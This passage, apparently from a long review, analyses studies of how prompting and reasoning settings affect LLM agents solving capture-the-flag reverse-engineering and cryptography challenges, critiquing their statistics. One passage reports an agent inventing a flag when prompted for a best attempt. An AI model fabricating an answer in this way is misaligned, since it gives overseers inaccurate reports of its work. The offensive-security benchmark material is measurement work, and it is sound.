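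These gains come from a small number of challenges. The published rates fit totals of 57 to 59 NYU challenges per setting, not 61, so a few runs seem to be missing without explanation. By those totals, ReAct solved seven more challenges than vanilla with GPT-5.4, five more with Codex, four more with GPT-5 and one more with Opus. Each count comes from single attempts, so an unlucky vanilla run would make any other prompt look good. This may have happened with GPT-5.4, which had the largest gain but scored five points below its predecessor, GPT-5, with the vanilla prompt.

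On the NYU challenges, the choice of prompt can matter almost as much as the choice of model, although the authors conclude that the model dominates performance and the prompt is secondary. With the vanilla prompt, the four models span about 21 points, from Codex to Opus. For GPT-5.4 alone, the four prompts span about 19 points, from the ledger to ReAct. The prompt also affects how the models compare. The authors find that newer models are not reliably stronger, and their main example of a decline is the five-point drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. With ReAct, these two models are less than one point apart.

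In a partly comparable study of coding agents, *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) compared two harnesses, one with a 350-character prompt and the other with a 5,602-character prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate was about 19 points higher in the harness with the longer prompt, but the newer Claude 4 Sonnet's was only about 4 points higher. They infer that stronger models depend less on prompts, although the harnesses also differed in their tools. Opus fits this pattern with ReAct, but not with the ledger or Reflexion, as it gained seven points with each.

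### Changes in what the agents did

To see how the agents spent their effort, Benkraouda and colleagues also wrote a program that sorts every action into one of six states, such as reading the binary's code, running the binary or writing a script. ReAct and Reflexion runs looked similar to each other and quite different from the rest.

| Average over the four models | Vanilla | Ledger | ReAct | Reflexion |
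|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached validation | 3% | 3% | 13% | 15% |
| Repeat analyses of the binary per run | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Median run time in minutes | 4.1 | 6.1 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The meaning of the first row is unclear because the authors define validation in two ways. Their list of states equates it with submitting a flag, while their appendix describes it as checking a candidate answer before submitting it. If it means submission, 3% seems far too low for vanilla prompting, since agents using it solved more than half of all the challenges. But the harness may have credited flags that the agents never submitted. Udeshi and colleagues count a challenge as solved if the correct flag appears anywhere in the agents' conversation. So the rise to 13% and 15% could mean that agents checked their answers more often, or only that they submitted them more often.

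A repeat analysis occurs when an agent analyses the whole program from scratch after an earlier agent in the same run has already done so. ReAct and Reflexion agents did this about a third as often as vanilla agents. The design of the D-CIPHER harness matters here because every executor starts with an empty history and may have to examine a file that a previous executor has already examined. Udeshi and colleagues blame this for at least one failure in their own tests. By default, D-CIPHER also trims an executor's history to its last five actions and outputs but keeps its written reasoning, so a prompt that produces more written thoughts leaves the executor with more lasting notes. In a harness with one agent and a complete memory, ReAct might have much less repetition to remove.

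The models also differed in how much they repeated themselves. In what appear to be vanilla runs on the NYU challenges, GPT-5 re-analysed the binary about 9.6 times per run, GPT-5.4 5.3 times, Codex 2.2 times and Opus 1.4 times. These counts only partly fit the explanation that ReAct helps by cutting repetition. Opus repeated itself least and gained the least from ReAct, but GPT-5 repeated itself by far the most and gained less than GPT-5.4 or Codex.

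### Whether the behaviour causes success

The authors argue that ReAct and Reflexion help by changing what agents do, and they support this by comparing solved runs with failed ones on the NYU challenges. Their measure is Cliff's delta. To calculate it, take every possible pair of one solved run and one failed run, and compare the two on some behaviour:

δ = (share of pairs in which the solved run scores higher) − (share in which the failed run scores higher)

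A value of +1 means that every solved run scores higher than every failed run, and 0 means that neither group tends to score higher.

| Behaviour | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|
| Moving from reading code to writing a script | +0.22 to +0.38 |
| Time spent writing and running scripts | +0.09 to +0.34 |
| Switching between kinds of action | +0.04 to +0.23 |
| Time spent running or debugging the binary | −0.30 to −0.16 |
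| Repeat analyses of the whole program | −0.26 to −0.21 |
| Repeating earlier commands | −0.48 to −0.36 |

The clearest difference between solved and failed runs is in repeated commands. Ignoring ties, the failed run repeated commands more in 74% of pairs (effect size −0.48). Solved runs more often moved from reading the code to building a solver, a script that works out the answer. These differences had the same direction for all the models and prompts.

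The paper says that the better prompts work by increasing validation and reducing re-analysis, but it gives a delta only for re-analysis. The evidence that validation separates solved runs from failed ones is therefore much weaker.

Even on re-analysis, comparing solved and failed runs can't separate the causes of failure from its consequences. A solved run stops as soon as the agent has the flag, while a failed run goes on. On the NYU challenges, the median solved run took 1.9 minutes and the median failed run 12.2. A longer run gives the agent more chances to repeat itself, whatever the reason for its failure. Difficult challenges may also cause both repetition and failure. Many of these challenges require a script to recover the flag, which partly explains why solved runs contain more scripting.

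Mehtiyev and Assunção show how much task difficulty can distort such comparisons. They studied 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when they compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed ones. Validation, which in coding means running tests, was still associated with success across agents, although one agent solved 78% of the tasks with almost none. Benkraouda and colleagues don't report their contrast for each challenge, so some of it may disappear when runs are compared on the same challenge.

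Evidence also suggests that re-reading code is more a sign of a weaker agent than a problem for a capable one. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) compares people and agents on the same reverse-engineering tasks and finds that strong agents keep fetching new parts of a program, while people go back over code they have already inspected. The best agents matched top human results on small programs. If skilled people can revisit code and succeed, making an agent revisit code less often won't necessarily improve it.

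Comparing prompts gives stronger evidence on this point than comparing solved and failed runs, because the same models faced nearly the same challenges under each prompt. The two prompts that reduced repetition also had higher average solve rates on the NYU challenges, while the ledger changed neither repetition nor the solve rate by much. The paper's explanation predicts this pattern, but the evidence is only four averages. The ledger's success with Opus doesn't fit the explanation well, and Reflexion changed behaviour as much as ReAct did but solved fewer challenges. A direct test would keep the vanilla prompt, reduce repetition another way, such as by giving each executor the earlier analysis, and check whether the solve rate rose.

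### Where failed runs stall

The paper divides reverse engineering into eight stages to locate failures more precisely. Simple rules detect the stages that leave a visible trace, such as running a disassembler. A judge model, which isn't given the run's outcome, determines whether the agent reached the stages that require understanding.

Suppose the gardener now has a small program that asks for the password, shifts each letter three places along the alphabet, and compares the result with a stored text, "frsshu nhwwoh". The table shows each stage for this program and the share of NYU runs in the study that reached it.

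| Stage | In the gardener's program | Solved runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Identify the type of file | 100% | 99% |
| Surface mapping | Disassemble the program | 64% | 82% |
| Control flow | Find where it accepts or rejects a password | 54% | 54% |
| Recognise the algorithm | Notice that each letter moves three places | 76% | 46% |
| Name the algorithm | Call it a Caesar cipher | 44% | 21% |
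| Extract the constraints | State that the shifted password must equal the stored text | 49% | 19% |
| Build a solver | Write a script that moves the letters back | 81% | 54% |
| Flag | Produce "copper kettle" | 100% | 0% |

Solved and failed runs were about equally likely to reach an understanding of the control flow. They differed at the next stage, recognising what the program does to its input. The paper concludes that agents fail hard challenges because they lack comprehension. More than half of the failed agents still built a solver, though only 19% had stated the conditions that a correct answer must meet. These agents apparently wrote scripts before they had fully worked out the problem.

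Only about half of the solved runs reached the constraints stage, so the stages are not strict requirements. On picoCTF the pattern is reversed, and failed runs reached nearly every stage more often than solved runs. Benkraouda and colleagues suggest that agents solve most of these easier challenges by shortcuts that skip the full analysis. An agent that finds no shortcut has to do the analysis, and it gets credit for stages along the way.

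The results for each prompt include the average share of stages reached, but not which stages. For GPT-5.4 on the NYU challenges, that share rose from 52% under vanilla to 71% under ReAct. For Codex it fell from 58% to 57%, although Codex solved five more challenges. The judge model has to cite a passage from the transcript before it gives credit for understanding, so an agent that writes down more of its thinking may earn more credit for the same understanding. This can't fully explain GPT-5.4's rise, because the ledger also asks for more writing, and GPT-5.4's share fell to 48% under it.

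### How failed runs ended

The agent ran out of budget in half of the 852 failed runs and gave up in a quarter. In another 19%, the planner reached its round limit, and tool errors and timeouts accounted for the rest. The exit reason depended strongly on the model. Codex gave up in 98% of its failures, while Opus 4.7 ran out of budget in 85%. GPT-5 usually failed by running out of budget or reaching the round limit, and GPT-5.4 by running out of budget or giving up. Udeshi and colleagues had found similar differences between older models in the same harness, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often ran out of budget and GPT-4o most often gave up.

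The study breaks down exit reasons by model but not by prompt, so it can't show whether ReAct changes how runs end. An agent that has to write out its thoughts might notice that it is stuck and give up sooner, or it might find another approach and persist, as Model F seemed to do in the joint exercise.

Run times are the nearest available clue, but they are ambiguous. The median ReAct run took about half as long as the median vanilla run. But solved runs were much shorter than failed ones, and roughly half of all runs were solved, so a few additional solves can lower the median substantially. Agents solved about as many challenges with the ledger as with vanilla, but ledger runs took longest, probably because keeping the list up to date took time.

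Few failures turned into solves when the authors relaxed these limits and tried again, as the full results show.

| Change | Model | Failures tried again | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget raised from $3 to $5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 28 | 4 |
| Budget raised from $3 to $5 | GPT-5 | 29 | 3 |
| Round limit raised from 30 to 50 | GPT-5 | 9 | 1 |
| Persistence prompt | Codex | 47 | 7 |
| Persistence prompt and no giving up | Codex | 41 | 4 |

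The numbers in the last column follow from the published rates, which range from 10% to 15%. Most of the other runs also used up the larger allowance or hit a different limit. Codex, for example, no longer gave up but ran out of rounds instead.

### The case for a competence limit

Benkraouda and colleagues infer from these low rescue rates that agents fail because of a "competence limit rather than a resource limit". Stalling at the stages that require understanding is consistent with this, as is the overlap between prompts. If each model's attempt at each challenge counts as one case, then of the cases solved with at least one prompt, 72% were solved with all four and only 10% with just one. ReAct had ten of these single-prompt solves, the ledger and Reflexion five each, and vanilla two.

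The overlap is smaller without picoCTF, where nearly every prompt solved nearly every challenge. The unique solves total 22, which implies about 220 cases solved by at least one prompt, and picoCTF must account for roughly 95 of them. Without those cases, the overlap is a little over half on the NYU challenges, where the prompts had some effect. The study made only one attempt per setting, so it doesn't measure how much two runs with the same prompt would overlap. ReAct's ten unique solves may be due partly to the prompt and partly to chance.

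Agents solved 19 of the 154 failures they repeated under changed settings, or about 12%, and luck could account for all of these successes. Repeating the failures under the original settings, which the study didn't try, would work as well if the agent had a one-in-eight chance of solving each challenge. In that case the larger allowances didn't help, as the authors believe, but the agents could solve some of the challenges they had failed.

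The budget increases were also modest, since $5 is only about 1.7 times $3. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let agents use up to 50 million tokens on each of 71 CTF tasks. All ten models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4, were still improving at that limit. The threshold for improvement was low, at one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, but a test that stops at $5 could easily miss such gains.

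When Opus's failures were rerun with a budget of $5 instead of $3, it solved four of them, adding nearly five points to its solve rate over about 85 challenges. On the same logarithmic scale, that budget increase is 0.22 of a tenfold increase (log₁₀(5/3)). If the gain came entirely from the budget and continued at the same pace, the solve rate would rise about 21 points for every tenfold increase. This estimate is certainly too high, because rerunning only the failures can raise a score but never lower it. Still, the low rescue rate doesn't show that a larger budget would be useless.

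Studies of other challenges are divided on whether larger budgets help. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) avoids the problem of luck by applying smaller budgets retrospectively to completed runs, and finds that success on Cybench rises with the budget, though far from uniformly. In *CTFExplorer* (2026), which uses web challenges, raising the budget alone left solve rates unchanged, and agents tended to spend more without revising their earlier hypotheses. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) similarly attributes Model E's tendency to run out of tokens in the joint exercise to an inefficient strategy.

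The harness is another possible cause of the failures. In tests by Udeshi and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 15 of the 51 reverse-engineering tasks in NYU CTF Bench (29%) with D-CIPHER, 11 (22%) with the benchmark's own harness and 9 (18%) with EnIGMA. The sample is also small, but the results suggest that an agent may solve a task in one harness after failing it in another. Benkraouda and colleagues used only one harness and did not repeat attempts, and they acknowledge both limitations.

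Any limit they found applies only to particular models at particular settings. In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) built much larger reverse-engineering tasks from private programs that no model could have seen in training. Under standard conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 31.5% of them and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 26.9%. With no budget cap and no safeguards, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% at least once in four attempts. Because the model, budget and safeguards all changed, the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them. Even GPT-6 Astra still had difficulty recognising which of its candidate solutions was correct. A prompt that makes agents check their answers might help, but *Reveree* defines validation in two ways, so it is unclear whether the ReAct and Reflexion prompts made agents do this.

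## Adding and removing written reasoning in earlier benchmark studies

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues removed the written reasoning entirely in tests on Cybench, a more drastic change than those in the joint exercise and *Reveree*. Newer models have long since overtaken the two they used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so the scores are out of date. The comparison is still useful because few others on CTF challenges include an agent that writes no reasoning.

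### Cybench with only the action

The agent with the usual five fields and the one that filled in only the Action field each had up to 15 turns per task, and the best of three attempts counted. In separate runs, the agents worked through each task's subtasks in order, with five turns and one answer per subtask.

| Measure | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all fields | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, action only | GPT-4o, all fields | GPT-4o, action only |
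|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved without subtasks | 17.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Final flag found after earlier subtasks | 17.5% | 17.5% | 22.5% | 15.0% |
| Average share of subtasks correct | 51.1% | 49.5% | 40.1% | 44.4% |

The differences in the top row amount to one task out of 40 for Claude and two for GPT-4o. Even if GPT-4o's results differed only on those two tasks, the full format would do better on both by chance one time in four. Giving GPT-4o three attempts instead of one, with all five fields, also raised its total by two tasks, from five to seven. Changing the tools had effects of similar size. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the ordinary shell with an interactive terminal, GPT-4o solved three fewer tasks and Claude one more.

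GPT-4o's subtask score rose without the written reasoning, apparently because it answered more often. The published percentages fit a total of 171 subtasks, which would mean that GPT-4o answered 108 with all the fields and got 68 right, while the action-only version answered 124 and got 75 right. Claude went from 118 answers to 124, but its correct answers fell from 87 to 84. Each model therefore gave nine more wrong answers without written reasoning. A wrong answer scored no worse than a blank, so answering quickly made sense with only five turns per subtask. On a whole task, an answer ended the attempt, so answering quickly could leave as many as 14 turns unused.

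The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the agent also lost its plan and log. With a memory of only three turns, an action-only agent at turn 10 had no record of its first six. An agent with a complete history would have lost much less. The exact wording of the action-only prompt is also uncertain. The prompt printed under that name still requires all five fields, but this is probably a printing mistake, because agents in the transcripts returned only commands.

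### What the transcripts add

Zhang and colleagues also describe runs in which the action-only agent did badly. One task had a flag split into pieces. A GPT-4o agent using all five fields decoded one piece, noted that it looked like part of the flag, and then found the rest. In all three action-only attempts, the agent submitted one piece as the whole answer, once without decoding it.

In another task, an action-only agent wrote a script, ran it and looked through the challenge files. It then reread the script, ran it again unchanged and reopened a file it had read three turns earlier. By the time it reread the script, the turn in which it wrote the script had dropped out of its memory. That may explain the rereading, but the file it reopened should still have been in memory.

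Agents that write out their reasoning also repeat themselves, and a larger context window can make this worse. In *The Impact of Context Window Constraints on ReAct Agents*, Köse (2026) varied how much text an agent could hold while it worked on cryptography challenges. Agents with very little room tended to hallucinate, while those with plenty accumulated records of failed attempts, which made them more likely to repeat the same actions.

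The Cybench cases show that these failures happen, but not how often. Cybench selected them to illustrate a contrast, comparing one successful run with all the fields to three failed runs without them. Finding the rate would require counting premature answers and repeated commands in every run of both agents, including successful ones. The subtask results come closest to such a count for premature answers, and they show a small increase of nine wrong answers in 171 subtasks. The paper has no similar figure for repeated commands.

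### Palisade's agents on InterCode-CTF

Later in 2024, Turtayev and colleagues tested agents on InterCode-CTF at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In contrast to the earlier work, they started with a plain agent and added to it until it solved 81 of 85 tasks.

The plain agent had ten turns. It could see only its last five commands, and the harness cut each output to 500 characters. Before trying any reasoning prompt, the team gave the agent its full history, raised the output limit to 3,500 characters, allowed two more turns and installed more software. They also turned on structured output, an OpenAI feature that forces a model's response into a fixed format so the harness can always find the command.

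They then compared several ways of reasoning:

- Plan & Solve listed the available files, wrote a plan and followed it, with a second round of planning before turn 6.
- ReAct wrote a thought before every command.
- ReAct & Plan, which became the final agent, added one planning step before turn 12.
- Tree of Thoughts proposed five commands at a time, tried each one from the same starting point and kept the two most promising.

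Plan & Solve and Tree of Thoughts both beat the plain agent, but neither matched ReAct. Turtayev and colleagues call ReAct their most significant improvement. These results are reasonable evidence that thinking before every command worked better on these tasks than planning mostly in advance. They don't show how well the improved agent would have done without written reasoning.

The team also ran an ablation study, changing one feature of the final agent at a time. Each version had five attempts per task.

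| Change to the final agent | Tasks solved out of 85 | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | – |
| GPT-4o mini writes the thoughts and commands instead of GPT-4o | 71 | 10 |
| No structured output | 73 | 8 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 | 4 |
| No planning step | 78 | 3 |
| No added software | 78 | 3 |
| Commands limited to 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 | 3 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 | 2 |

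Structured output mattered more than the plan. Without it, the agent probably failed several tasks because it wrote a command or flag in the wrong form, even though its approach was right. Without the plan, the agent solved only three fewer tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. The team chose the final agent because it had the highest score, but some of its 81 solves may have been lucky, so the same agent might solve 79 or 80 on another run.

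No row in the table removes ReAct's thoughts, so their contribution is unknown. With GPT-4o, the plain agent solved 43 tasks with ten attempts per task, while the final agent without its plan solved 78 with only five. The written thoughts may account for some of that 35-task gap, but so may the team's other additions. The losses in the table can't show how much each feature contributed to the gap, because each loss was measured with the other features still in place, where they could compensate for the missing one.

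The paper also reports that the ReAct agent often solved a challenge in one or two turns. Such a run leaves almost no feedback to reason about, so interleaving thoughts with results can't have helped much. Some of these tasks were easy. The model may also have known a few answers already, because when the team told an agent to submit flags without doing the work, it got nine right.

### A single pass against a loop

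Several bachelor's theses from January 2026 at Delft University of Technology used the older kind of chain of thought, in which the model reasons once and then gives an answer. Their challenges came from *AICrypto* (2025), a cryptography benchmark that also has multiple-choice questions and proofs.

*Do Agent Architectures Matter for Crypto CTFs?* (Voet, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 in five agents with the same tools. Each agent tried 74 challenges once, with at most 30 turns and 30 minutes per challenge.

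| Agent | How it works | Challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Reasons once, then runs one script | 22 (29.7%) |
| ReAct | Alternates thoughts, actions and results | 26 (35.1%) |
| ReWOO | Plans all its tool calls in advance | 23 (31.1%) |
| ADaPT | Splits up the problem if a direct attempt fails | 25 (33.8%) |
| LATS | Drafts three plans, ranks them and pursues the best | 23 (31.1%) |

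The chain-of-thought agent and the ReAct agent both reason in writing, but only the ReAct agent can see the result of its first attempt and try again. Suppose both write a script to decode the gardener's cipher, and both scripts shift the letters forward instead of back. The ReAct agent sees nonsense in the output and can reverse the shift, but the chain-of-thought agent has already used its only script. The comparison therefore measures the value of feedback and further tries, and can't show whether written reasoning helps.

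Even the chain-of-thought agent had some feedback, because it first explored the challenge files in its own loop. This may be one reason the gap was only four challenges, which is small enough to be due to chance.

Voet attributes ReAct's advantage to debugging rather than to better cryptographic ideas. The chain-of-thought agent failed 52 challenges, and the thesis lists 33 code errors for it, such as calls to functions that don't exist. Many of its failures evidently ended with a crashed script that it had no chance to fix. ReAct could fix its scripts but solved only four more challenges, probably because in most of these cases it also had the wrong method or ran out of turns while repairing the script.

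Results by type of challenge fit the debugging explanation fairly well. ReAct did best on RSA, a widely used encryption system, where attacks are often standard but must be coded correctly. Chain of thought had the highest solve rate on classical ciphers. More elaborate agents often reached their resource limits before finishing. LATS ran out of time on 18.9% of the challenges, compared with 6.8% for ReAct, and ADaPT used 93% more tokens than chain of thought on the challenges it solved.

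In *Can Large Language Models reason?*, Taneva (2026) tested a wider contrast between two setups of Qwen3 32B, a much smaller model that anyone can download. The single-pass setup received the challenge files and had to answer without running code. The ReAct setup could run code, submit flags and make up to ten attempts of 20 turns each. Neither solved any challenge, so the solve rates cannot be used to compare them.

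The ReAct agent failed a challenge that hid an English message in Greek letters. It recognised that each letter stood for another, but it kept trying to call an online translation service from a machine with no internet access until its turns ran out. In other runs, it mixed up the required layout of thoughts and actions, so the harness couldn't find the command. A single-pass agent can't fail in that way because it has no tools to call. When the harness warned that time was nearly up and prompted the ReAct agent for a best attempt, it sometimes invented a flag.

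If Qwen3 had solved more with ReAct, the tools might well have been the reason. In *Measuring LLM Tool-Use Efficiency in Cryptographic Capture-the-Flag Competitions*, Iordache (2026) kept a ReAct loop throughout and changed only what the agent could run. Three models each made three attempts at each of 15 challenges. They succeeded in 5.2% of attempts without code and 43.0% with Python and its standard library. When they could install anything they liked, the rate was slightly lower, at 39.3%.

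That gain of 38 percentage points is about seven times the gap between chain of thought and ReAct in Voet's study. It is probably larger than the average gain across CTF challenges, because Iordache picked tasks on which tools seemed likely to help. Still, it shows how misleading a comparison can be when the "chain-of-thought" agent can't run code and the other agent can.

### Whether ReAct's gains come from its examples

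The original ReAct prompts contained worked examples, each showing a task similar to the one the model was given, with thoughts written between the actions. *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) draws on research on household and shopping tasks to argue that models succeeded by imitating those examples and that interleaving the thoughts with actions contributed little.

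Their main tests used AlfWorld, a text game in which the agent does chores such as putting a spray bottle on a toilet. They kept the number of examples at two in nearly every prompt and changed the thoughts or the examples themselves.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples without thoughts | 34.3% | 44.0% | 70.0% | 43.3% |
| ReAct | 27.6% | 50.7% | 26.7% | 56.6% |
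| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Thoughts replaced with a stock phrase | 30.0% | 41.0% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| ReAct with examples of a different chore | 1.6% | 5.2% | 3.3% | 6.6% |

The case against interleaving is strong for some models. GPT-4 did far worse with ReAct's thoughts than without them, and all three OpenAI models did better when the thoughts came together at the start. Claude is an exception. Replacing its thoughts with a phrase about taking a deep breath and working step by step cut its success rate by 27 points. With 60 tasks per prompt, the drop is too large to dismiss as chance, so the content of Claude's thoughts seems to have mattered. The shopping tests can't settle the question, because no model completed more than 8% of those tasks under any prompt.

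Every model did much worse when the examples showed the wrong chore. Bhambri and colleagues take this as evidence that ReAct depends on a close match between the examples and the task. But the wrong examples may have misled the models by showing them, say, how to heat an object when the task was to clean one. The wrong examples also hurt performance when the thoughts were moved to the start, with GPT-3.5 Turbo falling from 46.6% to 10.4%, so the weakness isn't specific to interleaving thoughts with actions. All of these prompts included examples, although a prompt without them would be most like a modern agent's.

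The part of the objection about imitating worked examples applies little to CTF agents that receive only instructions, because they have no examples to imitate. The typical ReAct prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the tools, the format and a few rules, with no solved task. Taneva's agent received a list of tools and general strategies, and in the thesis Taneva suggests adding solved challenges in the future. The Cybench prompt did include examples, but they seem to have shown how to format a response, not how to solve a challenge.

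The broader doubt, that the thoughts themselves may do little, still applies. Other studies of agents outside security report mixed results. In *ReflAct* (2025), which used text-based games, a ReAct agent outperformed one that acted without reasoning. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) found that the effect depended on the task. Without written thoughts, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell by about seven points on one set of tasks and rose by about seven on another. Removing thoughts hurt ordinary models most on tasks that require planning subgoals and tracking a changing situation, as CTF challenges often do.

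CTF challenges also differ from household chores in how much an agent can work out in advance. Bhambri and colleagues could move all the thoughts to the start because the game's world changes only when the agent acts, and they acknowledge that this wouldn't work in a world that changes by itself. A CTF agent can have trouble planning ahead even when nothing changes, because it may not know what kind of cipher it has until it opens a file. The closest CTF evidence on examples is the worked-example variant in the joint exercise, which raised neither model's average solve rate. If examples were the main source of ReAct's gains in CTF challenges, that variant should have done better, although a single example may have been too unlike most of the tasks to help.

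## Reasoning built into the model and reasoning asked for in the prompt

When Zhang and colleagues removed the written reasoning from their Cybench agents in 2024, little reasoning remained, because neither GPT-4o nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a separate stage for it. Developers have since trained many models, usually called reasoning models, to work through a problem in text before writing a response. Providers often hide this text or show only a summary of it.

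With these models, an agent may reason even when the prompt asks only for actions. Suppose the gardener's agent runs on a reasoning model and returns only a command to search the diary for rain. It may have worked out in its hidden text that it has half the password and needs the other half, or it may have guessed. The transcript would look the same either way. An instruction to think step by step would then change what the agent writes more than whether it reasons. The instruction could still affect the result, because written thoughts go into the agent's memory, while hidden reasoning may be gone by the next turn.

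Turning off a model's reasoning doesn't guarantee that the agent won't reason, either. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) sorts agents' hidden reasoning and visible output into eight activities, such as planning, retrieving information and interpreting it. Interpretation's share of the visible output was highest when reasoning was off, and it fell on all five sets of tasks when the setting went from "none" to "low". Apparently, some of the reasoning moves into the visible output when the model can't do it in hidden reasoning.

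Reasoning settings are hard to compare. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) notes that some providers offer a cap on thinking tokens, others offer levels of effort, and others offer only an on-off switch, and that the computing behind these settings is not equivalent. Changing a setting may also not change how much a model reasons. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), Claude Opus 5 worked much the same with a cap of 32,000 thinking tokens per request as with 4,000. It used a median of about 400 per turn, so it rarely came near either cap.

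### Step-by-step instructions for reasoning models

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured how the instruction to think step by step affected five ordinary models and three reasoning models. Each model answered each of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions 25 times under each of three prompts. One prompt demanded a direct answer with no explanation, one told the model to think step by step, and the third let it answer as it liked. The models had no tools.

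| Model | Kind | Average score, step by step compared with direct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Ordinary | +13.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ordinary | +11.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | Ordinary | +4.4% (not significant) |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | +3.1% |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | +2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reasoning | −3.3% |

The chain-of-thought instruction helped ordinary models more than reasoning models, though part of that gain probably reflects the harm done by the direct prompt they were compared against. The direct prompt banned explanation, while many ordinary models wrote out some reasoning when given neither instruction.

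For the reasoning models, the instruction added 10 to 20 seconds to each answer, an increase of 20% to 80%. Their direct answers must therefore have taken at least about 12 seconds, which is a long time to name one of a few options. The models were almost certainly still reasoning before they gave those answers, so the test compared hidden reasoning alone with hidden reasoning plus some additional reasoning.

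Average scores don't show that step-by-step reasoning made some models less consistent. Meincke and colleagues also counted the questions that a model got right in all 25 trials. On this measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1% with step-by-step reasoning, but Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by 17.2% and the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Flash by 13.1%. A small drop in accuracy can greatly lower this count. A model with a 99% chance of answering a question correctly gets it right 25 times in a row 78% of the time (0.99²⁵), but at 97% it does so only 47% of the time. Written reasoning seems to have introduced occasional mistakes on questions that the models otherwise answered reliably.

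Unlike these models, a CTF agent sees the results of its actions and can correct a bad line of thought, so the sizes of these effects can't be carried over to CTF tests. If the anonymous Models E and F already reasoned internally, the general pattern would explain why the joint exercise found no gain from its step-by-step variants. It doesn't explain the results in *Reveree*, where the ReAct prompt raised the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, both reasoning models. In that harness, written thoughts also served as notes.

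### CTF agents with reasoning on and off

Some developers let users switch off a model's reasoning, which allows a cleaner test than changing the prompt. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a report on the dangers of recent models, includes such a test on Cybench. Each agent attempted each of the 40 tasks once, with at most 15 rounds of action and three flag submissions.

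| Models compared | Solved without reasoning | Solved with reasoning | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 2 | Same model, different mode |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 7 | Same model, different mode |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | 9 | Same model, different mode |
| Qwen2.5 32B and QwQ 32B | 1 | 4 | QwQ had further training |

Shanghai AI Lab concludes that reasoning improves an agent's ability to solve CTF challenges, citing the three Qwen comparisons but not Claude's, which shows the smallest gain. The comparison with QwQ is the weakest evidence of the four because, although QwQ started from the same base as Qwen2.5, its extra training may also have improved other skills, such as programming. The same problem affects any comparison between DeepSeek's standard model, V3 (4 tasks solved), and its reasoning model, R1 (10 solved).

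Together, the three models that could switch modes solved 10 of 120 tasks without reasoning and 18 with it. The strength of this evidence depends on how many tasks they solved without reasoning but failed with it. If reasoning gained eight tasks and lost none, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 128 times. If it gained twelve and lost four, the result would occur by chance about once in 13 times. The gain was probably real for Qwen3 32B, but it didn't extend to every kind of agent task. On GAIA, a test of general assistant work, its score fell from 33.9% to 26.1% when it reasoned.

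With reasoning on, Qwen3 8B solved its first two CTF tasks but scored slightly lower on three of four security quizzes, so better access to security knowledge does not fully explain the gain. Shanghai AI Lab infers that reasoning helps a model apply what it knows. That is plausible, but two tasks are weak evidence.

Failed runs ended when an agent either used up its 15 rounds, which the lab describes as "cautious yet disoriented" behaviour, or submitted three wrong flags, which it calls "confident yet flawed". Both descriptions infer an agent's temperament from how its run ended. The weakest models mostly ran out of rounds, as did strong reasoning models such as o4-mini on tasks beyond their ability. The lab's main examples of agents that submitted three wrong flags are Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model. Reasoning might therefore make an agent less ready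 to guess, but the lab doesn't report totals for each ending with reasoning on and off.

Of the 90 successful runs, 83 succeeded with the first flag submitted. The lab takes this as a sign that agents can't correct themselves. To support that, it would need to report how many runs had a wrong first flag. Seven of those runs recovered, which would be a high rate out of 10 but a low one out of 300.

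The 15-round limit probably favoured reasoning. An agent can reason at any length within one round, but an agent that learns by trying things uses a round for each attempt. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna needed an average of 21.5 calls to the model with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort on tasks it solved at every setting. Many of the runs with reasoning off would have failed under a 15-round limit.

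A token limit has the opposite bias, because thinking and acting draw on the same allowance. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200,000 tokens per run. They took 16 challenges from Cybench and InterCode-CTF and rewrote each one's source code in 23 ways that left the solution unchanged, such as by renaming variables or adding useless loops. Four models tried every version five times at their default reasoning setting and five times at the high setting.

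| Model | Score at default reasoning | Score at high reasoning |
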